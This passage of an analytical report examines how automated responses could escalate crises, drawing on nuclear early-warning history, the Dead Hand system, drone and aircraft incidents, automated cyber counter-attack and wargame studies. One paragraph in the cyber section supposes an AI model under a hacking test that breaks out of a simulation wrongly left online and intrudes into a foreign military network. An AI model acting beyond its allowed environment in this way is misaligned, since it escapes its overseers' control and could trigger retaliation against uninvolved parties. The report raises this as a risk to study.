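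A score of this kind looks precise but depends entirely on the choice of factors and weights. The KGB also had its officers abroad look for physical signs of war preparations. In London, for example, they had to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night, so staff working late could be taken as a sign of war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

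In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. The Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs. According to intelligence records described by Jones and Hoffman in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, the alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons".

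When American intelligence noticed unusual Soviet activity, Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the alert. The exercise ended and Soviet forces stood down. The 1990 review praised the decision but noted that it was lucky, since Perroots did not know how worried Moscow was. With more complete information, he might have recommended raising the alert, as Soviet officers feared. An automated rule that matched every Soviet alert with an American one would have continued the cycle of alerts.

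Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Some argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack and that the alert was a limited precaution. Even if they are right, NATO's routine exercise caused a change in nuclear readiness, so the episode is better evidence for Bracken's first step than for runaway escalation.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their solution was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. It worked roughly as follows:

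1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. In peacetime it could not start a launch.
2. Sensors checked for light, shock waves and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its communication links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it had detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
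5. If those officers decided to act, they launched special command rockets. As the rockets flew over the country, they transmitted launch orders to the nuclear missiles still in their silos.

Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. It is unclear how much judgement the officers could have used, because they would have been underground, cut off from their superiors and dependent on the system's own sensors for evidence that the war had begun. The National Security Archive notes that Blair was uneasy about giving so few people this power "with so much automation".

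The system had an advantage over launch on warning. It required nuclear explosions before it would launch, so the false satellite signal that Petrov received could not have triggered it. A leader who trusted Perimeter could also wait during an ambiguous alarm, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it for this reason. Such a leader would not face the seven-minute deadline in the budget above.

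Perimeter's weak point would be a combination of events that resembled a nuclear attack, such as one nuclear accident during a crisis in which sabotage or a conventional strike had cut the communication links. The officers would then be the only safeguard. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operating, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system, also known as the Dead Hand, in a public quarrel with President Trump in 2025. Little else is publicly known about its current form.

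### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" that the United States should consider an automated system too. They worried about hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at great speed, and stealthy cruise missiles, which might go undetected until late in flight. These weapons could shorten the time for detection, decision and response so much that a president could not act. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions leaders had made in advance.

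The premise is reasonable because no briefing can help a president who has only two minutes to respond. An enemy may also be less likely to attack a country's leaders if it knows that killing them would not prevent retaliation.

But the proposal seems riskier than Perimeter. Speed is useful only if the system responds before warheads land, so it would have to act on warning data rather than wait for explosions. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 help show how reliable it would need to be. NORAD evaluated possible threats about 98 times a year. A machine that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of them would start a nuclear war about once a decade, and one that wrongly accepted one in a million would do so about once in 10,000 years. Modern sensors have different error rates, and nobody could verify a one-in-a-million rate by testing.

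Luke O'Brien, a US Army officer, replied in the same publication, War on the Rocks, that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Critics also pointed out that US submarines could already retaliate after a surprise attack. Airborne command posts and a clear line of succession are a safer way to ensure that a leader is alive to give the order. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use it.

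### AI in nuclear command systems in 2026

*AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026), published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), says that no government or strategist now proposes letting AI decide on a launch. China and the United States both said in November 2024 that people must keep control of that decision. The question now is how much AI should influence the information those people receive.

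Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on uses such as protecting NC3 networks from cyberattack, but it is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a more urgent situation, in which the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to both conventional and nuclear command systems.

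Missile warning helps reconcile the two descriptions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify missile threats. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. A nuclear alert could depend on such software even if nobody budgeted for it as nuclear AI.

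Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, raises the same difficulty about the phrase "human in the loop", which clearly covers the launch decision but may not cover the assessment of early warning data. A president could make every decision personally while seeing only information written by AI.

Better software could still prevent some false alarms. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for patterns that indicate a fault. Either method might have helped Petrov. In the hypothetical time budget, using faster processing to cut assessment from 5 minutes to 2 would also increase the time for the decision from 7 minutes to 10.

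On June 6, 1980, a program failed to catch a repeated error that engineers had written it to detect after seeing the fault three days earlier. This is a reason for caution about AI systems, which would have to recognise faults that nobody had seen. Agahi also notes that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context. Operators prone to automation bias may pass on a confident conclusion without the inconsistencies that exposed the 1980 alarms as false.

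The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that even accurate information can contribute to a disaster if it arrives faster than people can absorb it. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

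Their main evidence concerns "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical war with Iran. The United States could win by continuing the ground war, but a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes as options together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using either one rose to 40 percent.

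The experiment is good evidence that people can have accurate casualty figures and still not give them proper weight, and that the list of options can change their choice. It is weaker evidence about the effects of speed and overload. The respondents were members of the public, they were not facing a missile warning, and AI did not prepare their information. It is plausible that AI would make a real leader's judgement worse, but that claim depends on combining this result with other research on stress and automation bias.

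### How a conventional fight could spill over

An automated exchange between drones or ships could affect nuclear forces if it damaged systems that conventional and nuclear forces share. These include command networks, as well as satellites that warn of a nuclear attack but can also guide defences against conventional missiles. James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy expert, called this problem "entanglement" in 2018.

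Suppose one state disables a rival's warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get through. The rival may think the attack is meant to blind it before a nuclear strike. It has also lost one of its two independent warning systems. If the remaining system then raised a false alarm like Petrov's, officers would be more likely to believe it and would have no second sensor to check it against.

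Cyber operations are even more ambiguous. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how an intrusion into a satellite ground station could disrupt missile-warning data. The victim might not be able to tell whether the cause was a technical fault, natural interference or deliberate manipulation. Northeast Asia is especially exposed because missiles there can arrive within minutes and frequent tests keep forces at high readiness. Ariga expects the new technologies to reduce the time available and increase uncertainty, but does not think they overturn deterrence.

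The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that attacks on nuclear forces do not automatically lead to nuclear use. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and damaged strategic bombers at several air bases in June 2025. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that threaten its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded only with conventional weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think that Ukraine was preparing a nuclear first strike. Russia might have seen the same damage by American weapons as preparation for one.

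The case of India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, is less clear. The Arms Control Association states that India attacked nuclear weapons-related infrastructure during their 2025 war, though Indian officers denied striking a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan. The fighting stopped after four days and neither country used nuclear weapons, but outsiders know little about how either side's nuclear commanders reacted.

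A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could also cause a false alarm deliberately. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, considers hackers who use AI to corrupt warning systems for this purpose. Such an attack is probably beyond most non-state groups today, though AI could make it easier. Fake news can already reach senior officials. In 2016, after a website invented an Israeli nuclear threat, Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state. Israel's defence ministry had time to deny the story, but a false missile warning might leave only minutes to do so.

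## Encounters short of war: drones, ships and computer networks

Rival militaries often confront each other without going to war. Fighters crowd reconnaissance planes, warships shadow each other and drones stray across borders. Some of these encounters have ended in collisions or shootdowns, and governments then had to decide how to respond. In the best-documented cases, people made all the important decisions. These cases therefore show how people used the time that an automated response would take away, but not how two automated forces would behave.

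### Why fixed rules fit the grey zone badly

In a war, a navy can declare an area closed and treat any armed vessel inside it as an enemy. In peacetime its captains can normally shoot only in self-defence, so they have to judge whether an approaching craft is about to attack. A boat heading straight at a warship may be attacking or trying to frighten the crew, or its captain may be asleep. Radar measures the boat's course and speed, which could be the same in all three cases.

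Governments rarely announce exactly what would make them fire, because a rival could then safely do anything short of it, so rivals probe to find out. Defenders also have to tell threats from harmless objects. On one night in November 2026, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026), four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons moved from Belarus towards NATO's border. Under a rule to fire at anything unidentified, defenders could have fired most of their missiles at balloons.

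If a machine's red line is fixed, an opponent can find it by testing. Suppose a patrol boat's software jams any vessel that comes within a secret distance, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 metres. A rival sends a cheap uncrewed boat to 500 metres, sees whether it is jammed, and then tries the midpoint of the remaining range. Each pass halves the range, so seven passes locate the line to within 8 metres. The rival can then loiter just outside it for weeks, or herd a fishing boat across it so that the machine jams civilians. Varying the distance at random would make the line harder to find, but would also remove the predictability that Sacks thought could make an autonomous blockade stabilising.

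Decoys exploit the same rigidity in autonomous systems. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, consider uncrewed boats that imitate more valuable targets in the South China Sea. A sailor who falls for the decoy may still hold fire to keep his own position secret or to avoid starting a fight, but an autonomous system built to engage that type of target would attack.

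A machine can also mistake harassment for an attack. Fighter pilots sometimes fly very close to reconnaissance planes to intimidate them, and until the last moment a close pass looks like an attempt to ram. A fighter that is 200 metres away and closing at 100 metres a second will hit the plane in two seconds unless it turns. To save the plane, a defensive system has to fire before the fighter's intent is clear, so it will sometimes shoot down a pilot who only meant to intimidate.

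Finally, a rival may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. If a drone with faulty navigation crosses a border, its owner will blame a fault, but a government that had sent the drone deliberately would probably say the same. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iranian leaders treated the accident as deliberate aggression. The Forge quotes Ayatollah Khomeini urging Iranians to "go to the war fronts and fight against America". Iran did not widen the war, and about two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire plan for its conflict with Iraq. Leaders who see an accident as an attack do not always escalate, at least when they have time to consider the consequences.

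### The EP-3 collision of 2001

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off China's Hainan island. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that the EP-3 fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control. They made an emergency landing at a naval airfield on Hainan, where China detained all 24 of them.

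The collision followed months of harassment. Washington had formally protested about dangerous intercepts in December, and in January the same fighter came within 20 feet of an American plane. China claimed the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the American plane had been on autopilot, flying straight and level. The Congressional Research Service thought Wang had misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the crew.

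Both governments moved slowly. China announced the collision after about 13 hours, and the American commander in the Pacific gave his account after about 18. *China's air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, adds that President George W. Bush suspended reconnaissance flights near China and put his secretary of state, not Rumsfeld, in charge of the crisis. China did not use the military hotline. Diplomats eventually agreed on a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing but did not accept blame for the collision. China released the crew after 11 days.

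The effect of preset responses can only be guessed at, but they could have made things much worse at several points. The EP-3 was unarmed, but an armed escort drone with orders to protect it from any fighter within 20 feet might have opened fire in January, before the collision. A second F-8 was nearby on April 1, and software that classed the collision as ramming could have launched a missile at the damaged EP-3. An air-defence battery with a rule against unauthorised military aircraft could have fired as the plane approached Hainan. If the 24 Americans aboard had died, a carefully worded letter would probably not have ended the crisis.

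ASPI expects a repeat to be harder to manage, because relations are worse and Beijing would probably leave its hotlines unanswered again. It cites a near miss in May 2022, when China released chaff, material meant to confuse radar, into an engine of an Australian P-8 patrol plane. The plane was able to return to the Philippines.

### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike

Early on June 20, 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, over or near the Strait of Hormuz. In statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace, Iran said the drone had violated its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters, about 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land.

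Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Iranian general whose forces fired, said they had warned the drone ten minutes earlier, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian press review*. *Iran Chose To Take Out Drone Instead of Manned Navy Jet* (2019) reported his claim that they could have shot down a crewed P-8 nearby but had chosen the drone to avoid a possible all-out war. Hajizadeh had an obvious interest in appearing restrained, and his claim that the P-8 carried 35 people looks doubtful, since its normal crew is nine. But a US official confirmed that a P-8 had been in the area, though in international airspace, according to *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019).

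President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then cancelled them. He said he did so ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him they would kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He had already told reporters that having a man or woman on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States instead imposed more sanctions and, according to The Forge, carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries.

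The Forge classes the cyberattacks as escalation into another domain. They were also much milder than the strikes they replaced, so the case seems a better example of restraint than of escalation, though the restraint came very late.

Doubt about who had ordered the shootdown may have helped too. Trump suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake, and Vice President Mike Pence was not convinced that Iran's top leaders had authorised it. They held these views even though the head of the Revolutionary Guards had publicly called the shootdown a clear message.

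If the United States had instead programmed its forces to destroy any battery that fired on an American aircraft, they might have killed the Iranian crew within minutes, before anyone estimated the casualties or asked who had given the order. They might also have fired a week earlier, when Iran launched a missile at an MQ-9 Reaper drone and missed. Programmers could reproduce part of Trump's reasoning by setting a weaker response to the loss of uncrewed aircraft. Writing a rule for his suspicion that the shot was unauthorised would be much harder. All of this is conjecture, including the assumption that Iran would have answered the deaths of its soldiers with force.

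### The Reaper over the Black Sea

On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) describes how the jets repeatedly dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one struck its propeller. American forces had to bring the drone down in the sea. The collision was the first physical contact between the two militaries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea*.

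Russia denied causing the crash. Michigan Public (2023) reported that General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said the intercept and the aggressive flying were intentional, but answered "Don't know yet" when reporters asked about the collision itself. The collision, the most dangerous part of the incident, may therefore have been an accident during deliberate harassment.

The United States responded mostly by talking. Baldor and Copp (2023) reported in *Defense Secretary Austin, Gen. Milley say U.S. has resumed contact with Russia* that the two defence ministers spoke the next day, for the first time since October. A day later the United States published the drone's video in U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023). The video gave Washington a way to embarrass Russia without using force.

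The call did not settle the underlying dispute. Russia said the United States had provoked the incident by ignoring flight restrictions that Moscow had declared because of the war (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Washington insisted on its right to fly wherever international law allows. Two automated forces with those positions written into their software would have had incompatible rules from the start. A Russian battery might have fired at every drone that entered the restricted zone. A drone armed for self-defence might have counted the fuel dumping as an attack and fired at the jet, which would have killed a Russian pilot when the actual incident destroyed only a drone. Both scenarios are conjecture, and a Reaper would be a poor match for a fighter, but militaries are developing drones that can fight other aircraft.

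### Drones over Poland and Lithuania

Russian-made drones entered Poland on the night of September 9 to 10, 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister counted 19 breaches in his *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace* (2025). *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk later put the number of drones at 21, most of them from Belarus, and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. A NATO spokesman quoted by Good Morning America (2025) said it was the first time the alliance's planes had engaged potential threats in allied airspace.

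Polish and NATO air forces judged the intrusion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland (DW, 2025). NATO did not treat the intrusion as a direct attack, although officials acknowledged that the early evidence pointed to intent (To Vima, 2025). Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened, but did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. Tusk told parliament there was no reason to claim Poland was at war, according to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025). The War Zone (2025) reported that NATO announced no immediate change in its military posture, although two days later the alliance launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its eastern defences.

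An automated air defence that shot down intruders over Polish soil might have produced much the same outcome. It would probably have destroyed more drones, perhaps with more damage on the ground, but it would have killed no Russians and given Russia little to retaliate for. A rule that also struck the launch sites would have meant a NATO attack on Belarus or Russia. Both rules respond automatically to the same trigger, but the gain is well below 1 for the first and far above 1 for the second.

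Striking back can also endanger people on the ground, as the Baltic incidents of 2026 show. At about 1:20 a.m. on November 11, a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland, returned to Lithuania and went on to Latvia. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that NATO pilots found it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, and held their fire while it was over homes. Two later attempts to shoot it down failed, and fragments of a stray missile were found in a rural district.

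The drone came from Belarus, Russia's closest ally, but it may not have been Russian. Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia that night, and a Lithuanian military official thought some disruption during the attack might have sent the drone off course. Ukrainian military drones had strayed into Finland and the Baltic states throughout the year, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. If the drone was Ukrainian, following a rule to strike back along its flight path would have meant attacking Belarus over a drone belonging to a country that NATO supports. Following a rule to shoot down every intruder immediately might have caused wreckage to fall on Kaunas.

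Identifying intruders was no easier two weeks later. On November 27 Latvia sent an interceptor drone after another intruder, but the interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder came from or whether anyone had destroyed it (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

### Why the losses did not lead to war

Governments have often lost drones without going to war. Trump's remarks about the Global Hawk are unusually direct evidence that the absence of a crew mattered to the person deciding, and Hajizadeh's suggest that it mattered to Iran too. A government can also deny the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a pilot, and if it admits no loss, it has nothing to avenge. *Trump Says U.S. Destroyed Iranian Drone. Iran Says It Didn’t Happen* (Vahdat and Rising, 2019) reports that in July 2019 Trump said an American warship had destroyed an Iranian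 drone, and that Iran denied it.

These cases don't show whether the absence of a crew makes escalation less likely. The EP-3 collision also did not lead to war, though it killed a pilot and nearly killed 24 other people. Nuclear weapons, trade and the wish to avoid a bigger conflict may explain much of the restraint in every case. Experiments can test the effect of a crew more directly by varying only whether the aircraft has one.

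In February 2018, an incident that began with a drone escalated. The Forge describes how an armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria and Israeli forces shot it down. Israel then bombed the Syrian airbase from which the drone had flown. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened. The escalation came from Israel's response to the intrusion, not from Iran's loss of its drone, and the fighting intensified after Israel lost a crewed jet. People ordered the retaliation, so human control does not guarantee that a response will be small relative to the provocation.

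Uncrewed craft may also encourage riskier behaviour. The Forge argues that Iran would hardly have sent a crewed plane into Israeli airspace, and that Russian and Iranian commanders took more risks with the American drones because nobody was on board. Konaev and colleagues cite the view that autonomous patrols would make crises "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that lowers the overall risk of war depends on how much more frequent crises become and how much less dangerous each one is. For example, if a region has two crewed incidents in a decade and each has a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the total risk is about 4 percent. If drones raise the number of incidents to ten and cut the chance for each to 0.5 percent, the total is about 5 percent.

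That lower chance also depends on a person deciding that a lost machine is not worth a war. If software makes that decision, the decade could have ten incidents without the human restraint that made each one less dangerous.

### Cyber and electronic defence

A computer network can respond to an attack within milliseconds, but finding out who was responsible may take weeks. Many automatic responses are fairly safe. Software that blocks suspicious traffic or disconnects an infected machine acts only on the defender's own network, so its mistakes mostly hurt the defender. A counter-attack reaches into someone else's network, which could belong to an innocent party:

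1. An attacker breaks into a poorly protected hospital server in a neutral country.
2. From that server, the attacker sends malicious code to a military network.
3. The military's software traces the code to the hospital's address and automatically disables the server.
4. The hospital loses its patient records, while the attacker moves to another machine.

The neutral country would then discover that a foreign military had attacked one of its hospitals. Even a tracing program that was right 95 percent of the time would hit ten innocent networks if it launched 200 counter-attacks a year. Attackers could also choose whom to frame, so the mistakes would not be random.

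The sender of some types of internet traffic can forge the return address. In 1996 the CERT Coordination Center, an American computer security team, warned that one forged message could make two machines answer each other endlessly if each ran a simple test service that replied to whatever it received. The replies were harmless text, but they could clog a network, so administrators had to switch the services off. Someone who wanted two rivals to fight could try a similar trick on their automatic counter-attack systems by posing as each of them to the other.

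In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind to detect foreign cyberattacks and retaliate without human involvement. He objected that attackers often disguise their location. It is unclear whether the agency finished or used the program.

There is a strong case for blocking attacks automatically, since malicious code can spread through a network before anyone reads the alert. The case for automatic counter-attack is much weaker because retaliation can usually wait for an investigation once the defender has isolated the infected machines. An attack that keeps changing its route may be harder to contain by blocking alone, but the changes also make it harder to identify the right target for retaliation.

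Electronic warfare raises similar problems. Commanders who receive false satellite navigation signals may not know whether anyone is attacking them, as with the missile-warning data that Ariga discusses, and may take precautions that look threatening to the other side. A ship that automatically jams whoever seems to be jamming it would also affect nearby airliners and fishing boats. Its jamming could even send a drone across a border. Nobody has established whether Russian jamming diverted the drone that reached Lithuania, but if it did, Russia's electronic defences sent another country's weapon into Lithuanian territory.

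Intrusions can also happen without anyone ordering them. Suppose an American company tests an AI model's hacking skills in a simulation that its engineers have mistakenly left connected to the internet. The model could break into a real network while following its instructions for the exercise. If that network belonged to a foreign military, the defenders might trace the intrusion to the company and suspect the US government. If their systems counter-attacked automatically, they would be retaliating for an operation that no government had ordered.

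## Wargames and surveys with human participants

A real incident happens only once, so nobody can see how a government that lost a drone would have responded if the aircraft had carried a crew. Researchers can study such questions with experiments. In a wargame, people play commanders or officials in an invented crisis, and researchers can repeat the game with one detail changed. In a survey experiment, a larger number of people work alone, each reading one version of a short scenario and answering questions about it.

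Neither wargames nor surveys reproduce the fear and responsibility of a real crisis. Players may be bolder because they know nobody will die, or more careful because they know they are being observed. Experiments are therefore better at showing whether a detail of the scenario changes people's choices than at predicting how often a crisis would end in war.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The contrast suggests that losing a crewed aircraft provokes a stronger response, but Russia might have reacted more strongly to the jet because it was the second loss. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same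 invented crisis with and without a crew on the aircraft.

He randomly divided his 28 players, all of whom had military experience, into seven teams. In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 plane whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

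All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the aircraft, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed version to exactly those three.

The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". But they did not want to ignore it, because they thought Katunia might then attack again. Their plans included diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. The teams that lost a crew spoke more angrily and accepted more risk. Two of them planned to send troops into Katunia, partly to recover the bodies. Even so, they tried to limit the damage. One team considered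 attacking a company of missile launchers but settled on a single site, which an aircraft could hit without leaving Dakastan's airspace.

In the reaction model's terms, the drone teams had a gain well below 1, since they responded to a missile with protests and patrols. The teams that lost a crew probably had a gain closer to 1.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft was rescued. Officers therefore seem to consider firing at a crewed aircraft more serious than firing at a drone, whether or not anyone dies.

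The players and officers were American military personnel, who might give less weight to public opinion than elected leaders would. Katunia never responded to a team's plan, so the game measured only a team's first reaction to a single loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue, especially for a state with few drones.

Restraint after a shootdown may also encourage more shootdowns. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought retaliation was unlikely. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), a book based partly on these experiments, he concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. A Boston University report on a talk he gave about the book, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, describes the increase in conflict as a moral hazard, the same worry that Sacks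 raised.

### RAND's game in the East China Sea

The American think tank RAND ran a wargame in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The scenario was a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. According to an account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, the game went as follows:

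1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a large naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
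3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths of the game.
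7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. They suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The game stopped there. The American players said that they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the moves above are weak evidence for that. Machine speed may have contributed when China shot down the uncrewed aircraft, or in the final exchange between missiles and missile defences. But people had time to deliberate before the most important step, the sinking of the submarine. Japan and the United States sank it after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable.

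The game is better evidence that people misread what machines do. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the escalation partly to the unclear logic of China's AI, which left the American players guessing about the single destroyer. It also blames the low psychological barrier to attacking uncrewed craft. China may have seen little risk in sinking a cargo ship and shooting down aircraft with no crew aboard, but these attacks brought in the forces that killed its submariners.

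#### Autonomy settings as a signal

Players in RAND's wargame changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. Setting a ship's missile defences to automatic shows a rival that the ship will respond to an attack even if its commanders hesitate. This is a milder version of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because a defensive system only shoots at what is coming towards it.

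The naval exercise gave little support for using this kind of signal. China neither attacked the ships nor backed down, and its next move was the blockade. A rival also cannot see whether ships are set to automatic, so it has to trust an announcement. If it does, it may wonder whether the ships were switched because their side expects to start a fight. The automatic setting also increases the chance of an accident while the two fleets are close together. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, particularly signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

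#### Who decides and who is present

RAND used the game to think about two separate choices: whether people or machines make the decisions, and whether people or machines are at the scene. It rated the Japanese and American combination in the game, in which people decided and mostly machines were present, as less likely to escalate. It rated China's combination, in which machines decided and people were present, as very likely to escalate. The other two cells of this table follow from the same reasoning:

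| | Mostly people present | Mostly machines present |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | There is time to think, but mistakes cost lives | Escalation is less likely and mistakes are cheaper |
| **Machines decide** | Escalation is very likely and mistakes are costly | Mistakes happen quickly but cost few lives |

The fictional fight between two patrol boats began in the bottom right cell. It might have moved to another cell, because the shore missile battery could just as easily have fired at a crewed ship.

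The combination that RAND considered safer had a military disadvantage. Japan and the United States kept people in charge and mostly reacted to China, which chose when to escalate. A government that saw this result might conclude that it should give its own machines more freedom.

These findings come from one game with one group of players, and RAND called the work exploratory. RAND did not run a comparison game in which the same players had ordinary crewed forces. People have misunderstood blockades and sunk submarines without AI, so the game cannot show how much of the escalation the machines caused.

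### Whether crewed forces deter better

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. This result could have the same cause as Lin-Greenberg's finding that drones keep a crisis calmer, although the two seem to conflict. If a state will not retaliate for a lost drone, its rival has less reason not to attack it. During the Cold War, the American garrison in West Berlin was too small to stop a Soviet attack, but it was still a deterrent. The Soviet Union could not have taken the city without killing American soldiers, and Washington would have found it very hard to ignore their deaths. Attacking a garrison of robots would have carried much less risk of American retaliation.

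Crewed patrols may therefore prevent more attacks than uncrewed ones, but each attack that does happen is more dangerous. RAND added that allies may not see the replacement of crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to defend them. Deterrence, however, depends more on how the rival sees the change.

The two games had different outcomes after a drone was lost. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams would not bomb even a single missile launcher, while RAND's Japanese and American players sank a crewed submarine. One likely reason is that the RAND players had already seen a blockade and the sinking of a cargo ship, whereas Lin-Greenberg's teams dealt with a single shootdown. What happened in RAND's game is consistent with his warning about repeated attacks.

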